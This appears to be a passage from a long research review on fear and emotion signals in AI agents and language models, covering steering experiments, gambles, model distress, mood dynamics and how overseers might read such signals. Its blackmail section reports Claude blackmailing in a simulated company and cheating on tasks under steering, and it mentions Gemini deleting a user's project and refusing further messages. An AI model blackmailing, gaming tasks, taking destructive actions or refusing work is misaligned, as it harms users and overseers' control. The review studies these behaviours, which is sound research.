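*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear had a similar effect on a simpler question. The researchers steered another model, Qwen3-VL, while it processed photographs of faces, and compared the probabilities it gave to the answers "safe" and "dangerous". The table converts their results into the effect on a model that initially gave both answers equal probability.

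| Emotion added | Chance of "dangerous", first set of faces | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Fear | 88% | 76% |
| Anger | 93% | 81% |
| Happiness | 32% | 36% |

The steering changed the model's answers about emotion on 47 per cent of images, averaged over six emotions, but its answers about gender on only 2 per cent, so it did not simply disrupt the model's answers in general. The steering was strong, though, at half the length of a typical activation, or about seven times the strength used in the building test.

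The anger result is hard to explain as a change in the model's mood. In people, fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger tends to increase it, so an angry mood should have made the model judge things as less dangerous. A more natural explanation is that steering changed what the model saw in the picture, since someone with an angry face may well be dangerous whatever the observer's mood. Xing and colleagues found that the steered emotion appeared most strongly in the model's answers about the person in the picture, and less in its answers about the assistant. Their test also had no correct answers, so it can't show whether the model became better or worse at recognising danger.

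### Telling a model to be afraid

Gambles are a better test of caution, because the model has to give something up to be safe. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to choose between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. Qwen3-4B is a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. With no emotion added, it gambled almost exactly when the gamble was worth more on average. For example, it would turn down a sure $5 for a 10 per cent chance of $100.

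Researchers turned up fear in the model in two ways, by describing the emotion in the prompt and by steering. With fear in the prompt, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds, and even a mild description of fear had this effect. With steering, it gambled less, but its choices still depended on the payoff. In gambles that could lose money, the steered model accepted the risk of any loss only in return for a fixed extra gain, while the prompted model refused every gamble.

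By the first section's definition, the prompt produced avoidance rather than caution, because a model that turns down every gamble at any price is no longer responding to the level of danger. Steering came closer to caution, although Tak and colleagues found its effects smaller and less reliable.

The models' written reasoning suggests why prompting and steering give different results. A model told it is afraid tends to reason *about* fear, and may conclude that it should avoid gambles because the user wants it to act frightened, whereas a steered model reasons in a frightened tone. The prompting result may therefore measure how well the model role-plays.

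Fear also made the model's choices slightly less coherent. Tak and colleagues tested whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, along with three similar rules of consistent choice. Both methods of inducing fear modestly reduced how often the model's choices followed these rules, and stronger fear reduced it more. The model's choices would therefore be a little harder to predict, even for someone who knew its preferences under fear.

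A less direct prompt had much less effect. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game from the second section. Before playing, each model wrote a short scene that would provoke an emotion without naming it, and the scene stayed in the conversation for all 100 rounds. On average, emotion had no significant effect on how the models played.

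In some combinations of model and agent design, anger made the player less sensitive to penalties and could make it settle on a few decks too early in the game. Ho and colleagues concentrated on anger because it produced strong and consistent ratings when the models judged their own scenes, so their experiment provides little evidence about fear. It suggests that a few emotional sentences in a long task may matter less than an explicit instruction to feel something.

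### An emotional echo

Damasio's hypothesis is about emotion that returns when a situation resembles an earlier one. Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, built a version of this for Gemma 3 1B, a model with only a billion parameters. When the model reads about an experience, the system stores a fingerprint of the situation from an early layer and a pattern of emotional features from a late one. When a later situation has a similar fingerprint, the system adds the stored emotion back into the late layer:

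r′ = r + α(R/‖e‖)e.

Here r is the activation, e is the stored emotion, ‖e‖ is its length and R is the length of a typical activation. With α at 0.05, the "echo" is 5 per cent as long as a typical activation.

Glover first tested whether the echo's effect fitted the situation. The model read about a robbery, a dog bite and a fall in an abandoned warehouse district, and about pleasant visits to a market. It then continued stories set in other places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model like Gemma, rated how threatening each continuation was without knowing which version had produced it. On a ten-point scale, the echo raised the threat in a dark residential street from 3.5 to 4.9 and lowered it in the sunny market from 2.5 to 1.8, so it did not simply make everything more frightening. But the model's continuations separated dangerous places from safe ones even better when it was given a plain written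 reminder of what had happened instead, and adding the echo to the reminder brought no further improvement.

The result was different when the model had to make a choice. It could take a blue path, where earlier travellers had been hurt, or a red path, where they had been fine. This task is much simpler than the card game it imitates, because the model does not learn from its own wins and losses. It is still hard for this model, which strongly prefers blue and tends to pick whichever option comes first. Each condition had 40 valid answers, and the blue path came first in half of them. The last column is calculated from the other two.

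| What the model had | Good choices | With the bad path first | With the good path first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Emotional echo only | 22% | – | – |
| Written knowledge only | 52% | 10% | 95% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Glover compares the model that had only written knowledge to Damasio's patients, who could explain the game and still lose it, and concludes that the echo turns knowledge into action. The last two columns suggest a narrower conclusion. Knowledge alone was enough when the good path came first, and the echo helped only when the model had to overcome its preference for the first option. The echo may have added a feeling of danger to what the model knew, or it may just have weakened this unrelated preference. Adding a random vector of the same strength to the same written knowledge would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the four conditions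 did this.

The echo had no effect on choices until α reached about 0.2, four times the strength that changed the stories. At 0.2, about half of the model's outputs drifted into unrelated narrative. The table counts only valid answers. If most of the unrelated outputs were invalid, the model with both kinds of memory made a good choice in only about 40 per cent of all its attempts, which is worse than with knowledge alone. Glover expects larger models to need a weaker echo, and acknowledges that a single bad experience could leave an agent with something like a phobia.

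### The emotional profile of a safe model

Fear combines several qualities, and they may not all help. Psychologists often describe emotions on three scales: *valence* (unpleasant to pleasant), *arousal* (calm to excited) and *dominance* (helpless to in control). Fear is unpleasant, high in arousal and low in dominance. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered the model Qwen3-8B along each scale separately and tested how often it gave harmful, biased or false answers to prompts designed to provoke them.

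Making valence moderately negative, at −3 on a scale from −10 to 10, cut the probability of an unsafe output by 52.7 per cent. This is a relative reduction, so a model that produced unsafe outputs 20 per cent of the time would produce them about 9.5 per cent of the time. Lowering arousal to −3 cut the probability by 21.7 per cent, and raising dominance to +6 cut it by an average of 68.3 per cent.

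The safest settings in separate tests were low valence, low arousal and high dominance. Together they suggest a model that is pessimistic, calm and in control, though this combined profile is an inference, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the three scales overlap. Only the low valence resembles fear, which also involves high arousal and low dominance. If a designer made a model fearful to get the benefit of low valence, panic and helplessness might undo some of that benefit.

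The result for dominance is also partly misleading, because at +6 the model often gave a generic "I cannot answer" response, and the share of its answers that Sun and colleagues counted as valid fell sharply. Refusing is usually the right reply to an attack, but a test made up of attacks doesn't measure how often the model would refuse harmless requests.

Sun and colleagues also built an agent from the steered model, with separate modules to make plans, check them and carry them out. Lower valence and dominance made it reject its own plans more often. Some doubt was useful, since the agent completed 16 per cent more tasks at a valence of −3 than in its neutral state, but its success fell at the extremes. The difference in success rate between the best and worst valence settings was 145 per cent of the average rate. The agent performed best at an arousal of +3, whereas the model was safest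 at an arousal below neutral.

### Desperation and blackmail

Other kinds of distress can make a model behave worse. Goldenberg and Gross describe experiments in which Anthropic found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When given an opportunity to commit blackmail in a simulated company, the model did so 22 per cent of the time. Turning up the "desperate" representation while suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Glover, describing the same research, reports that amplifying desperation also made the model 14 times as likely to cheat on tasks by taking unintended shortcuts.

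Desperation and fear are both responses to threat, but a frightened agent withdraws if it can, while a desperate one has run out of acceptable options, or represents its situation that way. The difference matters to a designer because, as in the chronic pain simulation, fear helps only if the agent has a good way to withdraw. For a language model, withdrawing might mean stopping work or asking a person for help. If neither reduces the fear, a signal meant to produce caution could perhaps lead to blackmail instead.

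Subtracting fear from the building inspector removed every warning it gave, including the ten correct ones. If calm partly works by suppressing fear, the same adjustment that stops one model from blackmailing someone might stop another from reporting a dangerous building. Running both tests on one model at the same dose would help check this, but none of these studies did so.

The size of the blackmail effect also seems to depend on the model. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 31B, ran the blackmail scenario 100 times in each of four conditions. The model blackmailed someone 86 times without steering, 89 times with desperation added, 91 times with calm subtracted, and still 82 times with calm added.

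These numbers are in the expected order, but they do not demonstrate a causal influence, despite the claim in the project's summary. Even the largest gap, between 82 and 91, would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time if steering had no effect. The high starting rate left little room for an increase but plenty for a decrease, yet calm barely lowered it. The replication is large enough to rule out an effect of calm on Gemma close in size to the one on Claude, at least at the dose it used.

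### Gemma's breakdowns

Distress can also appear without any steering. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution, then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion.

Replies from Gemma 3 27B, an earlier Google model, showed more distress with each rejection. Its average distress score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or more. Some of its replies broke down into apologies, capital letters and rows of sad faces. Google's Gemini models also showed high distress, but their replies stayed coherent. Fewer than 1 per cent of conversations with other companies' models scored 5 or more.

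Differences in distress between models appear to come from the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Soligo and colleagues had raw and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partly written replies. The raw versions behaved much alike, but the later training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. Given a neutral opening to a reply about a number puzzle, the finished Gemma expressed high frustration 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the raw Gemma. The finished Qwen and OLMo never did.

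Reassuring Gemma in the prompt roughly halved its average frustration in three-turn conversations, but 10.5 per cent of replies still scored 5 or more. Training it to imitate 650 calm replies didn't work. Direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely, was effective. After one pass through 280 pairs, all about number puzzles, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent. The improvement extended to factual questions, matters of opinion and hostile users, and the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning.

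The treatment prevented breakdowns better than it ended them. When Soligo and colleagues started the treated model partway through an extremely distressed reply, 38 per cent of its continuations were still highly frustrated. No model recovered consistently. One likely reason is that a language model's earlier words are part of the input for its next ones, so distress can persist even in a model with no separate variable for mood.

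Most of this distress appeared only in what the models wrote. Soligo and colleagues say that their tests mainly drew out self-criticism, though they cite a news report of Gemini deleting a user's whole project after an apparent crisis of confidence. They also saw some refusals, including one in which a Gemini model said it would no longer respond to messages telling it that it was wrong. An agent that refuses in this way becomes less useful but no more cautious, because working on a number puzzle can't hurt anyone.

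Soligo and colleagues also worried that training might hide Gemma's distress rather than remove it, but two results suggest otherwise. Adjusting only the late layers failed to reduce the distress, while adjusting a few middle layers worked nearly as well as adjusting every layer. Their measure of emotion in the middle layers also fell. A later section discusses how far such readings can be trusted. They tested for other side effects but not for a loss of caution, so the training could have made Gemma less wary of real danger as well as less upset about puzzles.

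### Emotions or concepts of emotions?

Goldenberg and Gross object to Anthropic describing the result as "functional emotions", though they don't dispute that steering changed Claude's behaviour. In their view, emotions help a person interpret a situation and then reorganise how the person deals with it. When people are frightened, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross think Claude does some of the interpreting but none of the reorganising, because its representation of desperation is only a concept, which affects its output in the same way as anything else in the conversation.

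They also think Anthropic's representations are too uniform. Brain imaging studies have mostly failed to find a fixed pattern of activity for each emotion, and the same emotion looks different in different people and situations. One consistent vector for fear therefore resembles the meaning of a word more than a state of fear.

The evidence on uniformity is more mixed than this suggests. Xing and colleagues found that a model's direction for an emotion depends considerably on the material used to derive it. Directions from stories and from pictures had a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 means identical, yet they steered the model in much the same way. Goldenberg and Gross describe human emotions in roughly the same terms, as variable patterns with a common effect. *Functional Emotion Without Character* likewise treats fear as a family of states that vary with context, so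 one vector can only roughly approximate it.

A language model runs through the same sequence of layers every time it produces a token. Goldenberg and Gross argue that fear therefore cannot reorganise its processing by narrowing its attention or speeding up its decisions, but this is only partly right. The model calculates from its activations how much weight to give each earlier token, so changing the activations at one layer can change what later layers attend to. A model that reasons in writing can also take more or less time to decide. Sun and colleagues report that extreme arousal or dominance tended to make their model stop reasoning too early.

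Zhou's results suggest the same thing, since fear changed how the system described a building before it began to judge the building's safety. But nobody measured whether the system paid more attention to cracks and leaning walls, the kind of change Goldenberg and Gross ask for. The evidence that these emotions persist is also incomplete. In the steering experiments, the emotion lasted because a researcher kept adding it. Gemma's distress lasted without anyone adding it, but the evidence for that distress comes mostly from what Gemma wrote.

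For safety, whether the signal tracks danger matters more than what it is called. Steering gives good evidence that a signal changes what a model does, but little evidence that the signal follows how threatening the model's own situation is. A direction found using frightening photographs may represent other people's fear, and may not become more active when the model itself is about to delete the wrong file. Researchers could measure the direction's activity as an agent approaches a mistake it can't undo, then remove the direction and see whether the agent becomes more reckless.

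## When does a fear variable make an agent harder to predict?

A signal that tracks danger well can still make an agent hard to predict. Suppose a shock raises an agent's fear by 1, and fear otherwise falls by 10 per cent at each step. At every step the agent can take the same gamble, worth 0.5, and it does so only when its fear is below 0.5. The table shows the agent after one shock, and after two shocks five steps apart.

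| Steps since first shock | Fear, one shock | Choice | Fear, second shock at step 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Refuse | 1.00 | Refuse |
| 5 | 0.59 | Refuse | 1.59 | Refuse |
| 6 | 0.53 | Refuse | 1.43 | Refuse |
| 7 | 0.48 | Accept | 1.29 | Refuse |
| 15 | 0.21 | Accept | 0.55 | Refuse |
| 16 | 0.19 | Accept | 0.499 | Accept |

After one shock, the agent refuses until the seventh step. If a second shock comes at step five, it refuses until eleven steps after that shock. The offer never changes, so the agent seems erratic to someone who sees only the offer, but someone who also sees the fear level can predict every choice.

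If a shock comes every 20 steps, the agent settles into refusing 8 offers out of 20. An observer who sees only the offer can do no better than to predict acceptance every time, which is right 60 per cent of the time. By the first section's formula, this observer is uncertain by 0.97 bits per choice, and all of that comes from the hidden state. (Reading the fear level would not help with the incoherent output that very strong steering produces in a language model.)

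### Dependence on history

An observer can use a record of shocks in place of the fear reading, but the time since the last shock isn't enough. The agent accepts seven steps after a single shock but refuses seven steps after the second of two. The effect of a shock fades, and one from 22 steps ago adds less than 0.1 to the agent's fear, so an observer who knows the rule and has a recent log can estimate the fear level closely. The running risk level of a precommitted CVaR agent also depends on past luck, but good luck makes that agent more cautious.

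An agent's behaviour can depend heavily on its past and still be the same each time that past is repeated. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a language model a mood variable, which a program updated after every turn and described to the model in its prompt. All runs followed the same 25-turn script, which turned hostile at turn 6 and friendly again at turn 14. The mood became positive at turn 14 in all five runs when it kept 80 per cent of its momentum from turn to turn, but never recovered in any run when it kept 95 per cent.

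The five runs barely differed, although the model sampled its words afresh each time. This may be partly because the program judged mood from a fixed list of emotional words and the conversation was largely scripted. Subaharan measured the mood variable rather than the model's choices, so the experiment doesn't show how well an observer could have predicted them.

### Sharp and moving thresholds

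In the last row of the table, fear is 0.4991. A gauge accurate to two decimal places would show 0.50, so the observer couldn't tell whether the agent was about to accept. If the shock were 1 per cent larger than the observer assumed, the agent would accept one step later.

A softer rule would make the forecast less sensitive to errors in reading the fear signal, but it would also make the agent's choices more random. Suppose the agent used the temperature rule from the first section, with T = 0.1, to choose between a gamble worth 0.5 and a refusal worth as much as its fear. It would accept the gamble 42 per cent of the time when fear was 0.53 and 55 per cent when it was 0.48. Mistaking one level for the other would shift the forecast by only 13 percentage points, but even an observer who read the signal perfectly would predict each choice little better than a coin toss. An observer who can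 read the signal exactly is therefore better off with a sharp threshold.

In some systems the threshold moves as well. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, built a driving agent that hands control to an expert, either a person or another program, when its fear passes a threshold τ. Fear combines the predicted chance of an accident with the uncertainty of the prediction, and

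τ = τ_max − ρ(τ_max − τ_min),

where ρ rises from 0 to 1 with a running average of recent prediction errors. If τ can range from 0.3 to 0.7, a fear of 0.5 leaves the agent driving on a familiar road and makes it hand over on a strange one. An observer would need to see both fear and recent surprise to forecast the handover.

Hu and colleagues also keep the expert in control for a short time after each takeover, so that brief spikes in fear don't switch control back and forth. This makes the driving steadier, but to predict it, the observer also has to know how long the expert will stay in control.

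A designer could get a similar effect in the fading-fear agent with two thresholds: it would start refusing above 0.6 and accept again only below 0.4. After one shock, it would refuse until the ninth step. At a fear of 0.5, it would refuse if its fear was falling after a shock and accept if its fear was rising from a low level. Even someone who could read the fear level would need to know whether it had risen or fallen to that point to predict the agent's choice. Engineers call this *hysteresis*.

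In *When Regulation Has Memory*, Ziegler (2026) found hysteresis in a simulated agent that regulates its own uncertainty. The same target required different amounts of corrective control depending on whether the agent was moving towards a more demanding target or returning from one. The effect was much clearer in the corrective control than in the agent's overall state, so an observer who watched only the state could easily miss it.

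### Similar situations and several signals

Fear can also spread to things that resemble its cause. Suppose the shock came at a red door, and an orange door raises 80 per cent as much fear. From the fifth step, the agent would accept the gamble at the orange door while still refusing it at the red one. It would never refuse the gamble at a door that raised only 40 per cent as much fear as the red one.

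To predict this, an observer has to know what the agent treats as similar. The memory network in the pavement experiment by Sanchez and colleagues compares scenes as lists of numbers, so it may treat two scenes that look alike to a person as very different, or the reverse. They raise a related objection to agents that copy their avoidance from an already trained policy, because it is hard to find out what such an agent has learned to avoid.

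A second signal can make the pattern even stranger. Suppose the fading-fear agent also has a hunger signal that rises by 0.05 with each refusal and returns to zero when it accepts, and that the agent accepts when fear is below 0.5 plus hunger. After one shock it refuses four times, accepts at step 4, refuses at step 5, and accepts from step 6 onwards. An observer who could read only its fear would see it accept at 0.66 and then refuse at 0.59, even though lower fear should make it more willing to accept.

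*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) found a much larger interaction in trained agents. A signal that drew agents towards threats raised their death rate to between 70 and 82 per cent. Also lowering the discount factor, so that agents gave less weight to later rewards, reduced the death rate to zero. Dying in lava took several committed steps, which short-sighted agents didn't take. A forecast based on tests of the threat-seeking signal alone would have been very wrong about the two changes together.

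### Avoidance that sustains itself

In the opening example, fear fades whether or not the agent accepts the gamble. If the agent instead attaches its fear to the gamble itself and revises that fear only after accepting, one shock that sets the fear at 1 makes it refuse forever, because it never has the harmless experience that would lower its fear. Constant fear deprived Mahajan and colleagues' grid agents of experience in much the same way.

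This kind of avoidance makes copies of the same agent diverge. If the gamble gives a shock one time in 20, about 40 per cent of copies will have permanently stopped taking it after ten offers, and about half after 14. An observer who knows the program but not a copy's history can then only guess whether that copy will accept. After 100 offers, more than 99 per cent have stopped, so the observer can confidently predict refusal, but the agents have given up a gamble that may well have been worth taking.

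Prasad tested whether avoidance continues after its cause is gone. Agents could take a corridor lined with lava to a valuable goal, or an open path of the same length to a goal worth 15 per cent as much. At each step, they received a penalty proportional to the share of known threats in view. Under the heaviest penalty, no agent chose the valuable goal.

Prasad then removed the penalty and trained five of these agents further. On average they chose the valuable goal 20 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of ±39 points. Five agents would give this interval if one had recovered completely and the other four not at all. The fear signal was now switched off in all five, and the earlier fear affected them only through what they had learned, so reading the signal would not have helped tell them apart.

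A bonus for taking the feared route failed because the agents never went there to collect it. Penalising the safe route and gradually reducing that penalty to zero worked. With no penalty left on either route, 15 agents treated this way chose the valuable goal 93 per cent of the time on average. The method resembles exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear without their usual means of avoiding it. It is suitable only where the feared route is safe enough to try.

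### Distrust of one's own later choices

Avoidance can also reach places where nothing bad could happen for several steps, as with the planner in an earlier section that doubted it would turn back in time. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, model such an agent. Its learned values change by the rule

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γ(w max Q(s′,a′) + (1 − w) min Q(s′,a′)) − Q(s,a)].

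Here η is the learning rate and w is the agent's trust in its own later choices. At w = 1 this is the ordinary update from the first section. At w = 0 the agent evaluates each action as though it would make the worst possible choice at the next step. This assumption is false, because at that step the agent picks the action it rates highest.

Suppose a hall leads from the agent's home to a room with two doors. One door gives a reward of 4 and the other a harm of 10. The agent can instead choose safety, worth 0, from either home or the hall. Without discounting, the learned values settle as follows.

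| Trust w | Going from hall to room | Entering the hall | Choice at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Go |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | Go |
| 0.5 | −3 | −1.5 | Stay |

At w = 0.5 the agent stays at home, three moves from any harm, but if someone puts it in the room, it takes the good door immediately. An observer who had watched it only in the room would wrongly expect it to leave home. The agent stops leaving home when w falls below about 0.71, so two agents with almost the same trust can behave in opposite ways.

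The agent can keep avoiding the hall even after its trust is restored. Suppose w returns to 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The value of entering the hall is still −1.5, so the agent stays at home and learns nothing. Someone would have to lead it to the room 12 times before it rated entering the hall above staying at home. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that something similar may help explain why anxiety often returns after treatment. In one of their simulations, the negative values spread so far that the agent expected no reward anywhere and stopped acting.

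An experiment with a virtual predator supports part of this account. People who were more anxious fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones, and only the slow ones left them with later decisions to make. However, Zorowitz and colleagues point out that an agent would behave much the same if it trusted itself but believed that events outside its control would make it fail. An observer couldn't tell from its avoidance alone which belief it held, though the two beliefs need different corrections.

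### Mood as a running average of surprises

In the fading-fear example, shocks change the agent's fear, but fear doesn't change how bad a shock seems. If it did, the agent could swing between boldness and caution with nothing changing around it. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, describe this kind of loop for mood in general:

δ = r·fᵐ − v

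h ← h + η_h(δ − h), with m = tanh h

v ← v + η_v δ

The agent expects a reward v and receives r. Its surprise δ updates a running average h, and the tanh function converts this average into a mood m between −1 and 1. The constant f sets how strongly mood affects how large the next reward seems. When f = 1, mood has no effect. When f is above 1, a good mood makes rewards seem larger and a bad mood makes them seem smaller.

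Suppose the reward is always 10, both learning rates are 0.1, and expectation and mood start at zero. The first reward is a surprise of 10, which lifts the mood to 0.76. If f is 1.2, the second reward then counts as about 11.5. The expectation climbs past 10, and as the mood wears off, ordinary rewards become disappointing. The mood turns bad, rewards seem smaller, and the expectation drops too low, so later rewards are pleasant surprises again. In simulation, the agent's expectation settled at the correct value of 10 when f was 1, but kept swinging above and below it when f was 1.2.

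Eldar and Niv show that once a surprise sets the loop going, swings are certain when

f > exp[(1 + η_v/η_h)/r].

For the settings above, the limit is about 1.22, so the simulated swings at 1.2 appeared slightly below it. For a reward of 100, the limit is only 1.02. An agent with f = 1.1 would be below the limit when rewards were 10 and well above it when they were 100. Changing only the scale of the rewards could therefore cause swings in a previously steady agent.

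The same loop can be useful. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) describe an animal that gathers fruit from many trees. If rain makes all the trees more fruitful, a learner without moods has to discover this one tree at a time. If several pleasant surprises put the animal in a good mood, it raises its expectations of the remaining trees faster. Mood also speeds learning when rewards keep changing in the same direction, as in spring, when an increase in fruit means more increases are coming.

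If the trees are unrelated, though, mood carries the effect of luck at one tree over to the next, where that luck is irrelevant. Swings can develop if mood is too strong or lasts too long relative to the speed of learning. By the same logic, a driving agent has good reason to be wary at the next junction after several near misses on an icy morning, but not after a freak accident. Eldar and colleagues leave open, however, whether anxiety tracks bad outcomes in this way.

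The evidence from people is suggestive. Eldar and Niv had 56 people play slot machines before and after a draw in which they won or lost $7. Among those prone to unstable moods, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the draw, and losers preferred the ones they had played before it, although the machines paid equally well. People with steadier moods didn't show this bias.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,026 people without a clinical diagnosis to rate their happiness while they gambled (*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*). People with more of the traits specific to anxiety had larger mood swings, apparently because surprises affected them more, but the correlation was only about 0.1. Traits specific to depression were associated with smaller swings. The finding is about changes in mood, so it doesn't show whether anxious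 people's choices are harder to predict.

### When a danger signal steadies an agent

A learner without fear can also be hard to predict. The fearless Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues kept drifting back towards forbidden moves, so an observer who knew only its average record could hardly have predicted its next move. A fear model like that of Lipton and colleagues could stop such drift without adding a lingering mood, but with a short fear radius, only some of their Cart-Pole agents ended up safe.

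Prasad's experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether fear makes copies of an agent more alike. Prasad trained 30 agents at each strength of the fear penalty. The last column below assumes that each agent always makes the same choice, an assumption consistent with the published intervals.

| Weight of the fear penalty | Agents choosing the risky goal | Chance that two agents choose differently |
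|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 43% | 49% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

Weak fear may have made the agents slightly less alike, though with 30 agents the rise from 39 to 49 per cent could be chance. Strong fear made them identical, and therefore predictable, by making all of them give up 85 per cent of the available reward. It prevented no accidents, because the agents without fear already reached a goal in every test.

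Hu and colleagues report a more useful kind of steadiness, in which an agent's performance holds up better after a change of route. They trained driving agents on one route for 1,000 episodes and then switched them to another. Their agent's success rate fell less and recovered faster than those of an ordinary learner and FNI-RL, the earlier fear-based driving agent. However, only their agent could hand over control to an expert, and that expert had already trained on the new route. FNI-RL's success rate dropped clearly even though it also had a fear signal, so the expert's help probably explains much of the difference.

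None of these 2026 experiments measured how well an observer could forecast the same agent's next choice with and without a fear signal. Prasad compared separately trained agents, and Subaharan followed a mood variable through a single script. A proper test would give each agent many different histories, present the same offer after each, and compare the accuracy of forecasts made with and without access to the fear level.

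It would also need many training runs. In the safe-learning benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, the margin of uncertainty around a result shrank from about 90 per cent with two runs to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Even five runs may be too few to find an occasional reckless agent. If one run in ten produced such an agent, the chance of seeing none would be 59 per cent with five runs and 4 per cent with 30.

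## Can overseers read such signals?

An observer who can read an agent's fear level can often predict choices that otherwise look erratic. In the previous section's examples, the observer already had a correct reading, but getting one can be hard. A designer may have defined fear with a formula or trained a network to estimate it, but nobody put the signal in a language model on purpose, so an overseer has to find it first.

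### A number with a known formula

A signal that the designer defined is the easiest to read. The program can log the cleaning robot's Insight signal at every step, and anyone who has the last five temporal-difference errors can recompute it by averaging their sizes. Hilpert and colleagues found that the signal adds to what a teacher can see. Insight peaked during the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards visibly improved, and kept returning in smaller waves after its behaviour had settled. Someone watching only the robot might have missed the learning in both periods.

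An overseer can still misread Insight even though its formula is public. An Insight of 0.2 could come from five errors of 0.2 or from a single error of 1, and the single error could be a broken vase or the robot's first arrival at the exit. Vases also produced the highest average Insight. Hilpert and colleagues compare this to trauma, but it happens simply because the robot avoids vases and so rarely gets the chance to correct its estimates there. If later rewards are ignored, the error is still 0.35 after ten collisions from the same direction, while 50 arrivals at the exit would shrink the error there to 0.005. High Insight at a vase is therefore a sign that the robot's estimate is still poor, and only a weak guide to how dangerous the vase is.

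A log is most useful for tracing behaviour to its cause. If a robot keeps avoiding an empty corner, an overseer could search the log for an old spike in the signal and find that a vase once stood there. But a correct log doesn't prove that the logged number drives the behaviour. In Prasad's experiment, some agents kept avoiding the valuable goal after the fear penalty was gone, when a log of the penalty would have shown only zeros. To check a designed signal, an overseer should recompute it from the raw records, then change it by hand in a fixed situation and see whether the agent acts as the formula predicts.

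### A score without reasons

A trained fear network is harder to interpret. The fear model built by Lipton and colleagues gives each state a score between 0 and 1, which a program can log as easily as Insight. The overseer can see how dangerous the network rates the state, but not why. A high score near a cliff might depend on the edge, or on a background feature that happened to appear before most of the falls.

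The score is also not the probability it resembles, because the network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. If a share b of the states that the agent actually meets are dangerous, a score F from a well-trained network corresponds to a true risk p, where

p / (1 − p) = [F / (1 − F)] × [b / (1 − b)].

If b is 1 per cent, the score must reach 0.99 before a catastrophe is as likely as not. An overseer can test this by grouping states with similar scores and counting how many came before a catastrophe.

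Missed dangers are harder to count. To be 95 per cent confident that a network misses fewer than 1 per cent of dangers, an overseer needs about 300 dangerous test cases with no misses, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even that result would apply only to dangers like the ones in the test. The Road Runner agent in an earlier section found a corner of the screen that its overseers hadn't thought to include. It therefore makes sense to let an agent search a simulator for disasters that get low scores. The overseer could also find out what the score depends on by editing a scene one feature at a time, for example by removing the cliff edge but keeping the background.

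In *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2016), agents compute fear by looking ahead, so they can report both the level of fear and the anticipated event that caused it. An overseer can check a report such as "I expect to fall at the next step." But the report is only as reliable as the agent's model of the world, and an agent that doesn't foresee a danger will report no fear of it.

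### A direction that someone has to find

To read a fear signal in a language model, an overseer first has to derive a fear direction from examples, and the result depends on the method. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, compared two methods, one in which the model wrote stories about 20 emotions and one in which it read prepared passages. Jeong then measured how similar the 20 directions were, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

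Writing separated the emotions better than reading in all seven models that allowed a comparison. In SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average similarity between emotions was 0.36 with writing and 0.67 with reading. The layer mattered even more. Similarity was 0.36 halfway through SmolLM2 but 0.96 a quarter of the way through, so a "fear" gauge at the earlier layer would respond about equally to any emotion.

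Even in the best layer, a fear gauge also picks up other emotions. At a similarity of 0.36, three units of another emotion would register as about one unit of fear. Opposite emotions did not have opposite directions in any model, and in SmolLM2 even "happy" and "sad" had a similarity of 0.32.

Jeong also steered nine models and measured how far the reading for each emotion moved. These are the results for five of them.

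| Model | Change in "calm" reading | Change in "desperate" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 19 | 49 |
| GPT-2 | 56 | 88 |
| Gemma-2 2B, instruction-tuned | 70 | 137 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 438 | 876 |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 2,733 | 4,932 |

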